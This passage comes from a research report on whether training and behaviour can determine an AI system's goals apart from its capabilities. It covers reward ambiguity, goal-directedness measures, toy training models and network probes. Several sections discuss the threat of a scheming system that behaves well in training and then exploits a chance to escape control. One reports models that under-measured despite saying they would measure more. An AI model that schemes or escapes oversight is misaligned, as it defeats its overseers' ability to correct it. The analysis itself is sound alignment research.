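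One such change is *potential shaping*. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for going from s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the walker gets a reward of 1 for entering the kitchen, where the walk ends. The hall has a potential of 10, and the other rooms have a potential of 0.

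| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom to hall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |
| Hall to bedroom | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

The best plan is the same under the original and shaped rewards, even though the shaped ones look like those of someone who loves the hall and hates the kitchen. Going from the bedroom to the kitchen is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with the original rewards and 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 with the shaped ones. Going to the hall and back is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 with the shaped rewards, so the walker gains nothing by collecting the bonus repeatedly. Leaving a room cancels whatever the walker gained by entering it, so all plans from the same starting point change in value by the same amount and keep the same ranking.

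The next table gives some of the results. A noisy chooser is someone who makes random mistakes, but makes worse mistakes less often.

| Data | Changes that make no difference to the data |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| How often a noisy chooser takes each action | Potential shaping, and changes that keep the average reward of every action the same |
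| The exact total reward of every complete path | Potential shaping in which starting states have a potential of 0, and changes to moves that nobody can reach |
| A noisy chooser's comparisons of any two stretches of path | Changes to impossible moves |

In the last row, noise makes the data more informative because, in the model that Skalse and colleagues use, how often a person makes mistakes depends on how strong their preference is. With one setting of the noise, a person picks the better of two paths 73 per cent of the time if their total rewards differ by 1, and 88 per cent of the time if they differ by 2. Someone who never made a mistake would reveal only which path was better. But the observer needs unlimited comparisons and the exact formula for the noise, and real people are unlikely to follow any such formula exactly.

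A change to a reward function that preserves an action's average reward in one environment may not preserve it in another. Suppose a drinks machine dispenses coffee half the time and tea the other half. Pressing the button is worth 0.5 on average to someone who values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, and also to someone who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, so both will use the machine in the same way. But if a new machine always dispenses coffee, pressing its button is worth 1 to the first person and 0 to the second.

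Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action has different consequences in a new environment, behaviour in the old environment may put no limit on the action's average reward in the new one. The result assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome. It does not apply to all data, because an observer could ask whether the person prefers coffee or tea.

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question the observer cares about. Most of the kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues studied are enough to find the best policy in the same environment. An exception is a set of comparisons by someone who never makes mistakes. If we know only that a person prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, we can't tell whether they would rather have tea for certain or a coin toss between coffee and water.

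*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures how large an error the ambiguity could cause. Its method considers every reward function that fits the data and gives the answer with the smallest possible worst-case error. In the demonstration, a simulated driver values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The method must estimate how much more the driver values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left, and the true difference is 0.39.

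Six pieces of feedback narrowed the answer to somewhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The method used the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking any reward function that fitted the feedback could have given an error of about 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the feedback had not settled which policy the driver preferred, and an observer who looked at only one reward function would not have known this.

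The same ambiguity affects attempts to find out what training has taught a language model. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's outputs before and after training to make it less toxic, and looks for a reward function that ranks the later outputs higher. Many reward functions do this. To narrow them down, the method requires a larger difference in reward for pairs that its current estimate ranks wrongly or almost equally. This necessarily leaves fewer candidates, and the paper reports better results on detoxification than earlier methods. But requiring a larger difference is an extra assumption, so the right reward function may not be among those left.

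### Beliefs and desires

People's actions depend on their beliefs as well as their desires. In the standard theory of choice, for each option, a person multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world by the utility of the result in that state and adds up the products, then picks the option with the highest total. Probabilities and utilities therefore affect the choice only through their products.

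Suppose Ann thinks sun and rain are equally likely tomorrow, and values an ice cream at 10 in the sun and 4 in the rain. An ice cream voucher valid only in the sun is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her, and one valid only in the rain is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. Ben thinks sun has probability 0.8, and values an ice cream at 6.25 in the sun and 10 in the rain. The same vouchers are worth 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 and 0.2 × 10 = 2 to him. Both choose the sun voucher. Ann chooses it because she prefers ice cream in the sun, while Ben prefers ice cream in the rain but chooses it because he expects sun.

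If Ben's utilities for everything else are also 0.625 times Ann's in the sun and 2.5 times hers in the rain, the two will agree on every choice whose result depends on the weather. In general, an observer can replace the probabilities π(s) with any others π′(s) that are positive in the same states, and compensate by changing the utility of each result x:

u′(s, x) = u(s, x) × π(s)/π′(s).

The products are the same as before, so the choices are too.

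In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices, and only one set of probabilities seemed to fit those choices. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* explains that the probabilities are unique only because of an implicit assumption that the utility of a result does not depend on the state of the world. Savage's axioms do not imply this assumption, and an observer cannot test it by watching behaviour. Without it, infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same choices. Herman Rubin reached a similar conclusion in 1987, when he derived the standard theory from weaker axioms that did not separate utility from probability.

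Several economists have tried to recover the separation by using evidence beyond ordinary choices. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, also use the preferences a person would have if the states had some hypothetical probabilities. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that these probabilities are chosen arbitrarily, so the method does not guarantee a unique answer. It develops an alternative by Karni and Schmeidler that does.

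*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalizes Karni and Schmeidler's main result. It uses preferences over lotteries that determine both the state and the prize, such as a ticket with stated odds of "ice cream and sun" and "ice cream and rain". Because the ticket states the odds, Ben's preferences among such tickets would reveal that he likes ice cream better in the rain. His ordinary choices would then reveal how likely he thinks rain is. But nobody can offer him a ticket that controls the weather, so the observer would have to ask him what he would prefer rather than watch what he does.

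A mouse that always turns left may prefer the cheese on the left, or it may think cheese is more likely to be on that side. Knowledge of the world is one of a system's capabilities, so this is another way behaviour can fail to separate capabilities from goals.

### How precisely to specify a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that even if an observer had established that the mouse wants the cheese, its goal would still be unclear. The mouse might want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. If a goal is a list of conditions, one can always add another, and the longer list will fit the behaviour equally well if the added condition has been met every time so far.

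Experiments can answer some of these questions, for example by replacing the cheese with cream cheese or feeding the mouse first. But each experiment tests only a few conditions, and one could always add more. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a chosen model fits the system. This conclusion seems too strong, because the mouse can want the cheese and not the dish even if there is no exact description of what it wants.

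### Measures of goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) base a numerical measure on this idea. They model agents that pursue a given goal at every level of competence, find the level that best predicts the system's behaviour, and calculate how much better it predicts than a random guess.

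For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A random guess gives each move a probability of 0.5, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. The best model of an imperfect cheese-seeker gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese and 0.2 to moving away, so its average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

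A clumsy mouse can therefore get a positive score. But a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for the goal of reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. That would be sensible, but it assumes that a mouse that avoids cheese does not want it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot establish this.

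The score also depends on what the goal may refer to. If the goal can refer to the system's own actions, any deterministic policy can get the maximum score, just as a reward for every step the walker takes explains the walk perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using goals that refer to outcomes, such as being on a particular square.

One of their experiments shows the problem of precision numerically. They calculated the best policies for a small grid in which the target region covered between one and four squares. As the region grew, the policies' scores for the goal of reaching it fell, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence of aiming for it. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The policies headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the goal the researchers had used to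 calculate the policies.

A low score could mean that a system does not have the goal or that it is bad at pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations by testing the system's capabilities first. They define

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

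In one task, a language model must build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are inaccurate. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use its errors on that test to simulate the towers it would build if it took the same care in the larger task. The score is the model's actual gain over random towers divided by the simulated gain. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17 and the actual ones 16.5, the score would be 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

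Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Most did not fully use their capabilities on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something about the models and not just the tasks.

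This measure can help distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of ability, but the researchers have to specify the goal in advance. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may also have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly. A model with a low score for building tall towers might therefore be fully pursuing a compromise between height and speed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure may reflect limited capabilities and combines tests of behaviour with measurements of the model's internal activity.

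### When a partly identified goal is enough

Watching a system in more environments can rule out many reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer can determine the reward function, except for its scale and an added constant, by seeing optimal behaviour in environments that cover every possible way for actions to have consequences. The scale and constant make no difference to what the person prefers. In the drinks machine example, watching both people use the machine that makes only coffee would be enough to tell them apart.

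Moving the kitchen helps less if the observer does not know how rational the walker is. It would show whether the walker was repeating a fixed sequence of steps, but it would not rule out that the walker hates the kitchen and has a perverse way of planning that leads there wherever the kitchen is.

A walker who hates the kitchen and plans perversely will arrive there at the same time as one who loves it, so someone who only wants to predict the walker's behaviour does not need to tell the two apart. Someone who wants to help does, because a shorter route would help the walker who loves the kitchen, while a locked door would help the one who hates it.

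People who worry about what an AI system will do mostly need to predict its behaviour. Two explanations that give the same predictions about everything the system will ever do are equally useful for this, even if they attribute opposite goals to it. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the whole policy, whereas developers know only how a system has behaved so far. To predict from a goal what it will do next, they need the goals that fit its past behaviour to imply the same behaviour in new situations, and the drinks machine example shows that they may not.

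Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers make their assumptions clear and use the measures only in suitable settings. If we cannot tell whether a mouse wants cheese or relief from hunger, we can still predict that it will choose the cheese over the dish when it is hungry, but we cannot predict what it will do after a meal.

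## Which parts of the theorem carry over to goals

No published work appears to apply the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues to the goals and capabilities of a trained system, so the application here is this report's inference from their mathematics. Whether it works depends on what kind of ambiguity goals have, whether goals vary in the training data, and whether a goal can change while the rest of the system stays the same.

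### Two kinds of ambiguity

Program A paints each picture as often as program B does, and the two differ only in the hidden numbers behind the pictures. This is a *relabelling ambiguity*, in which two internal descriptions yield exactly the same data or behaviour everywhere. Another example is the walker who loves the kitchen and the walker who hates it but plans perversely.

The counting argument needs an *off-training ambiguity*, in which two systems behave the same on every training input but differently on others. A schemer that behaved well forever would be harmless, whatever its hidden motives. The mouse in the maze has an off-training ambiguity too, because a mouse that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the dish go different ways once someone moves the cheese.

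In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) separates the two problems for networks that learn from labels. Such a network computes its answer in two steps, f = c(h(x)), where h turns the input x into an internal description and c turns the description into an answer. If the network recognizes birds, we could add the brightness of the background to its description and have c ignore it. The network would give the same answer for every possible picture, but its description would now contain something irrelevant to birds. Sevetlidis proves that the answers determine a property of the description only if every permitted pair of h and c that gives those answers shares the property. Two networks can therefore have different descriptions even if their answers never differ, whereas most research on unreliable networks concerns models that score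 equally well in testing and then behave differently in use.

The theorem's learner could correspond either to a researcher who tries to infer a system's goal from its behaviour or to the network in training. The researcher is like the learner that receives only pictures, and faces a relabelling ambiguity. The network only has to end up with some way of behaving, without working out anyone's goal, and its rewards may not determine what it does on new inputs. The theorem fits the researcher's problem much better than the network's, but the argument about scheming is mainly about the network.

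### A model with two weights

Both ambiguities appear in a model small enough to work out by hand. Its output is

w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>,

where x<sub>1</sub> might measure how close a square is to the cheese and x<sub>2</sub> how close it is to the dish. The developers want the output to equal x<sub>1</sub>, but x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are equal throughout training. Any weights that add up to 1 then fit perfectly. The weights (1, 0) track only the cheese, (0, 1) only the dish and (0.5, 0.5) both equally, and even (3, −2) makes no errors.

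Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight by a small amount proportional to

(x<sub>1</sub> − output) × the input that the weight multiplies.

Since the two inputs are equal, both weights change by the same amount, so the difference w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub> stays constant. Starting from (0, 0), each weight rises to 0.5. Starting from (0.3, −0.5), the sum has to rise from −0.2 to 1, so each weight gains 0.6 and the model ends at (0.9, 0.1).

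The size of the features also matters. If x<sub>2</sub> is always three times x<sub>1</sub>, the second weight changes three times as fast and multiplies an input three times as large. Starting from zero, the weights end at (0.1, 0.3), so the second feature supplies 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of the correct output.

| Starting weights | Size of x<sub>2</sub> in training | Final weights | Output for x<sub>1</sub> = 1, x<sub>2</sub> = 0 |
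|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Same as x<sub>1</sub> | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0.3, −0.5) | Same as x<sub>1</sub> | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| (0, 0) | Three times x<sub>1</sub> | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 |

All three models make no errors in training, and the correct output in the last column is 1. Repeating a feature has a similar effect to enlarging it. With six copies of the dish feature, as in the maze experiment with six dish grids, all seven weights would be 1/7 after training, and the dish would supply 86 per cent of the output. The mouse's network is not linear, so this explains at most the direction of the effect there.

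Weight decay removes the influence of the starting weights. If every step also shrinks both weights by 0.1 per cent, a difference of 0.8 between them falls to 0.29 after 1,000 steps and to about 0.005 after 5,000. Training keeps their sum close to 1, so they end near (0.5, 0.5) wherever they started.

This model has no separate part for goals. Its two weights together produce all of its behavior, yet training determines one combination of them and leaves another unchanged. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that networks lack a separate part for goals, but this does not show that training determines what a network will do in new situations.

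The model is equally a problem for the counting argument. The weights that fit form an infinitely long line, and nearly all of that line is far from (0.5, 0.5), so counting solutions gives little basis for predicting the result. But if the starting weights are random with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, the final value of w<sub>1</sub> has a standard deviation of only 0.007 around 0.5. The result is highly predictable even though the data do not determine it, and it is also wrong, since the developers wanted (1, 0). Training can therefore strongly favor one of the many solutions that fit the data without favoring the intended one.

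Skalse and colleagues make a similar observation about reward functions that a system learns from human data. They write that if the system can reach very different states in its new environment than in training, the learned reward there will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

Training data that never separate the features are an extreme case. Suppose that both features equal 1 in 99 of every 100 examples, and that in the other one only a single feature is present, with a value of 1. That feature is the cheese half the time and the dish the other half. Unlimited training without weight decay then reaches the weights (1, 0). But the error in the difference between the weights shrinks about 400 times more slowly than the error in their sum, so a shorter run that started from zero would stop close to (0.5, 0.5). The weights are identifiable, because unlimited data determine them,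 but a developer with a limited training budget would still get the wrong model.

The same model can show relabelling if its calculation is split into two steps. One network describes its input as (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) and adds half of each number. Another describes it as (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>), ignores the first number and takes half of the second. The two networks give the same output for every input, even when the features differ. Adding an example with x<sub>1</sub> = 1 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0 to the original training data would determine both weights, but no example could show whether a network has a separate coordinate for the dish.

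The internal difference can matter if training resumes. Suppose both networks train further on that one example, and only their second step can change. The network with separate coordinates ends up computing x<sub>1</sub> + 0.5x<sub>2</sub>, and the other computes x<sub>1</sub> + 0.75x<sub>2</sub>. Both get the example right but give different outputs when only the dish is present. So a relabelling ambiguity doesn't affect predictions about a finished system, but it may affect predictions about how further training will change it.

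The two-weight model leaves out most of what makes scheming worrying. It cannot plan or reason about its training, and it performs well only because two features coincide, whereas a schemer would not need them to. The model is built so that the sum and difference of its weights are separate, but people disagree about whether goals and capabilities separate in this way. A deep network builds its own features, and changing one layer affects how the others learn, so a quantity as simple as w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub> would rarely stay fixed.

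### Flies and black dots

Belrose and Pope discuss an old philosophical version of the same problem. Where frogs live, small black dots are nearly always flies, so frogs that aim at black dots catch as many flies as frogs that aim at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection therefore cannot favour one kind of frog over the other, and he regarded this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, Belrose and Pope reply that Fodor wrongly assumed a frog has one perfectly precise inner goal. In their view, evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and the same is true of training.

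Giving up precise inner goals deals with the relabelling ambiguity, because if two descriptions of the frog agree about everything it would ever do, we may not need a further fact about which is correct. But it doesn't remove the off-training ambiguity, which becomes a question about what the frog will do rather than what it wants. If someone rolls a black pellet past the frog, it will either snap or not, and evolution among flies may not have settled which. Similarly, the two-weight model has no goal in any serious sense, and its output still ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 when the features separate.

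Belrose and Pope could answer that pellets are rare. That is reasonable for frogs, but developers often use AI systems in situations that training did not include. In the scheming scenario, the unfamiliar situation is a real opportunity to escape control.

### Whether the goal varies in the data

The theorem concerns two or more factors that vary, so it does not cover the maze experiment, where the walls and starting positions change but the rewarded goal does not. The goal is not a factor of variation in that data, just as hue is not a factor in a collection of discs that are all red. The mouse hasn't failed to disentangle the goal from the rest of its data, because there was no variation in the goal for it to recover.

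Writers have different aims, such as getting a refund or selling a car, and these help determine what they write. A language model learns from many people's text mostly without labels for those aims, so they are hidden factors in much the sense that Locatello and colleagues use. Writers also differ in what they know and believe, which is easy to confuse with a difference in aims. If a review praises a bad restaurant, the reviewer may have enjoyed the food, or may have hated it and taken money from the owner.

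This is probably where the theorem comes closest to goals, but the goals are the writers'. A model that recovered them perfectly would understand people better, which is a capability, but it might not pursue any of those goals itself. Belrose and Pope argue, however, that if training data show a goal being pursued and a model imitates the data well, we can usefully describe the model as pursuing a similar goal. They acknowledge that the data may show many conflicting goals, and that nobody knows which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

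Developers can also make the goal part of the input, as when a user types an instruction. The learner then observes the goal directly, so it acts like a label or another auxiliary variable, and the impossibility result no longer applies. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show how much varying the goal can reveal. They consider an agent that chooses actions based on a goal and the history so far. Its environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The agent need not be perfect. If its *failure rate* is δ, its chance of achieving any goal up to a certain length is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

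Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out those probabilities approximately. Their method relies on goals with two alternatives, such as a maintenance robot having to either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If a competent robot goes to fetch the engineer, that was probably the surer way to succeed, so its choice is evidence about how hard the repair is.

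To measure a probability more exactly, suppose that a worn switch starts a motor 70 per cent of the time. The agent has to press the switch 100 times and must commit itself at the start to one of two outcomes: the motor starts at most k times, or it starts more than k times. A perfect agent picks "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 onwards. The change at 70 out of 100 gives the probability, although nobody asked the agent for it. For an agent that can handle goals with up to n steps, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

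√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that succeeds at long and varied tasks must therefore have learned a good deal about how its world works, whatever its design. The result does not cover agents that only have to bring about a state at the next step. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that does this optimally whatever the probabilities are, so we cannot infer the probabilities from its choices.

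They also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents violated the theorem's assumption because they failed completely at some goals of every length tested. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or partly randomize their choices. For agents that randomize, the failure rate has to be below one half and the guarantee is weaker, but they still have to learn about their environment.

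Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems:

| Known | Recovered | What has to vary for a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Behaviour (planning) | Nothing |
| World model and behaviour | Goal (inverse reinforcement learning) | The environment |
| Goal and behaviour | World model | The goal |

Ann and Ben, who choose the same ice cream voucher for different reasons, show why the variation helps. Suppose someone asks each of them only to maximize the chance of getting an ice cream. Ben would pick the sun voucher because he thinks sun is more likely, and Ann would have no reason to prefer either. Because the goal is fixed, their choices reveal their beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem also works for beliefs. If an agent does nearly as well as possible, judged by its own world model, the method recovers that model, even if the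 model is wrong.

This partly supports the idea that capabilities can be separate from goals. A system that handles many goals in one environment must have knowledge that serves all of them, so at least its world model is not tied to a single goal. The argument does not cover a system with one fixed goal, which may have learned only the specialized skills that *Orthogonality is expensive* describes. It also concerns what someone could work out from the agent's behaviour, and Richens and colleagues state that it does not show how the agent uses its knowledge.

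More importantly, the method assumes that the agent pursues the goals it receives. If the agent is secretly doing something else, the estimates could be wrong. Training varies the instructions, so the system can learn to separate them from everything else, but its reason for following them stays constant, as the mouse's goal did. In every training episode the system earns reward by doing what the instruction asks, so "follow the instruction" and "do whatever earns reward" coincide, just as the cheese and the dish did.

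### Whether the goal is a separate coordinate

In a disentangled description of trained systems, one coordinate would be the goal, and someone could change it without changing the capabilities. The orthogonality theorem of Simon and colleagues has two main conditions that are useful for testing this idea: effects must be at right angles, and every combination of values must be possible. Goals and capabilities seem to violate both.

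In one model, a mouse has skill c, from 0 to 1, and preference g, from −1 (it wants only the dish) to 1 (it wants only the cheese). At a junction with the cheese on the left and the dish on the right, it goes left with probability 0.5 + 0.5cg. A mouse with skill 0.8 and preference 0.5 goes left 70 per cent of the time, and so does a mouse with skill 0.5 and preference 0.8. They behave alike because only the product of skill and preference affects the choice, as with probabilities and utilities.

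A second junction, with both objects on the left, can separate skill from preference. Suppose the probability of going left there is 0.5 + 0.5c. The more skilful mouse goes left 90 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. An observer who knew the formulas for both junctions could work out each mouse's skill and preference. However, the effects of skill on the two probabilities are (0.5g, 0.5) and the effects of preference are (0.5c, 0). Multiplying these pairs entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.25cg, which is zero only if the mouse has no skill or no preference. Otherwise the effects are not at right angles, because greater skill makes a mouse better at getting what it prefers. This example is invented, but the same thing should happen in any system that uses its abilities to pursue its goal.

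The condition on combinations fails because a system's goal can only involve concepts the system has. A mouse that cannot tell cheese from wax cannot aim at cheese rather than wax. If we plot systems by their capability and the complexity of their goals, there will be no simple systems with complex goals. The points will fill something more like a triangle than a square, and stretching each axis separately cannot turn that shape into a square.

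We could instead measure a goal's complexity as a share of the most complex goal the system could have. Every combination of this share and capability would then be possible, but only because the share's definition already includes capability. The share no longer describes the goal alone, just as a child's weight-for-height percentile doesn't describe weight alone.

Learning can also undermine the concepts in which a goal is expressed. A chemist in 1750 might have wanted to remove phlogiston, a supposed substance of fire, from a metal. If the chemist then learned that phlogiston does not exist, the goal would have to change.

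Some concepts should be more stable than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions but may use different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her concept is some function of Bob's, so that it is possible in principle to translate his concepts into hers. Their answer involves two parts of the world that both agents observe, such as two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium. Alice's concept must meet two conditions:

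- *Mediation:* once we know the value of the concept, one part gives no further information about the other.
- *Redundancy:* each part on its own is enough to determine the value.

The temperature of the gas approximately meets both conditions. We can determine the temperature from either region, and once we know it, the molecules in one region don't help us predict those in the other. Bob's latent variables must also account for everything the two regions have in common. That includes the temperature, since either region reveals it, so Bob's variables must determine it. The conditions are also necessary for the guarantee, because Bob could use the complete state of one region as his latent variable, and Alice's concept would be a function of it only if that region alone determined her concept.

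Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. The result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agents must agree on how to divide the world into parts, which is the kind of built-in assumption the theorem requires. Some datasets also have no concepts that satisfy the conditions.

If what a user wants leaves clear traces in several separate parts of a conversation, a model that predicts conversations well may have to represent it in some form. The model would then have a concept of the goal its developers intended. The result concerns only which concepts a system has, so it doesn't establish whether the model pursues that goal.

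Because goals refer to concepts, the length of a goal's code depends on what the system has learned. Suppose a goal consists of a pointer to one concept in the world model. A pointer needs about 10 bits if there are 1,000 concepts and about 20 if there are a million. If all pointers were equally likely, the intended goal's probability would fall from about one in a thousand to one in a million as the system learned more. But a learner might give short codes to the concepts it uses most, and a system that worked out what users want throughout its training would use that concept constantly, so its code could be short. A formula that adds a fixed code length for the goal to a separate length for the capabilities is therefore at best an approximation.

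A goal can depend on capabilities and still be largely open, because a capable system has many concepts it could aim at. Similarly, hair length depends on gender in photographs of faces, but we can still tell the two apart. Because of the dependence, though, we can't expect to recover the goal by applying the orthogonality theorem, or assume that the goal varies independently of everything else.

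### What each view can take from the theorem

Disentanglement research has proved that pairs of pictures can determine content while leaving style open. People who think that training leaves the goal open can cite this as an example of data determining one thing but not another. The impossibility theorem itself supports them less than it seems to, because the rival descriptions in it all make the same predictions. It therefore gives no reason to expect a system that behaves well in training to behave badly later. It also gives no probabilities, which are needed to estimate the risk of scheming.

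Those who think a system learns its goal together with its capabilities can point out that no network generalizes without an inductive bias. The same bias may well determine what the network does in cases its training data don't cover, as it does in the two-weight model. However, Locatello and colleagues require a bias that suits the process that generated the data. Success at finding short paths is evidence that the bias suits mazes, but weak evidence that it suits the choice between cheese and dish, because training never tested that choice.

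Relabelling is the best support for the view that a goal is not a determinate factor, but it does not establish that view. If several pairs of planner and reward function produce identical behaviour, behaviour alone gives us no reason to call one of the reward functions the system's real goal. The system may still have one, just as either program A or program B painted the discs even if we can never tell which from the pictures. Sevetlidis lists direct measurement of the internal description among the kinds of evidence that can settle what a network's answers leave open. A researcher who has a trained network can examine its weights and internal activity, whereas someone with only the pictures cannot inspect the program that made them.

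## Whether a goal can be found inside a network

If a network's goal is a separate part, a researcher should be able to locate it inside the network, read it and edit it. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on systems and tasks much simpler than the ones in the argument about scheming.

### Reading the task from the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard tried the most direct approach, which is to read a network's goal from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to sort points from two bell-shaped clouds, but the clouds' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. They then gave the trained weights to a linear and a nonlinear classifier to identify which task each network had learned. Neither classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of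 weights can serve the same goal.

Suppose, for example, that a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and that one task needs ab to be positive while another needs it to be negative. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both suit the positive task, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) suit the negative one. The two weights together determine the task, but neither gives any clue to it alone, so a classifier that adds up evidence from each weight separately can only guess.

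The experiment shows that a task can be hard to read from raw weights, not that it is absent from them. Anyone with the weights could identify the task by running the network on points from both tasks and seeing which it sorts correctly, unless the same boundary solves both. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that their classifiers' biases might explain the failure, though they think the cause is deeper.

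The result has little bearing on agents that plan. These networks sort points, and their "goal" is just the task they learned. They have no planner that could be given a different target, so they can't have a goal that is separate from a planner. A system that plans routes to many places has to keep track of its current destination while it plans, so a researcher has a better chance of finding that destination in its internal activity.

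### Reading a destination from a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to identify what was on each square.

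Probes showed that the model's activity contained an approximate map of the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7 per cent of the squares correctly, while a linear one identified only 39.1 per cent. The nonlinear probe found between 83 and 99 per cent of the goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it also marked neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

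The researchers compared this map with the model's behaviour. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available on the decoded map, compared with about 87 per cent on the real grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were correct on the decoded map. The researchers take this to suggest that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. That is plausible, but the real grid was still the better predictor overall. With only four possible moves, some mistakes will also match an inaccurate map by chance.

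Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had written out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, the probe got the first five moves all right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The map's accuracy, however, fell from about 75 to 60 per cent after the reasoning. So the model's activity contained some information about a plan, but mostly about the next step or two.

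The location of the goal square is a fact about the grid. The prompt specified which square was the goal, and a model trying to avoid that square would also need to represent its location. Decoding the location from the network therefore shows that the model represents where the goal is, which is a capability, but not that the model is trying to get there.

The model's behaviour also showed an influence that these probes were not designed to detect. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A probe finds only what its labels describe, so a researcher who looks for a model's official goal could miss other influences on its behaviour.

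### Reading without steering

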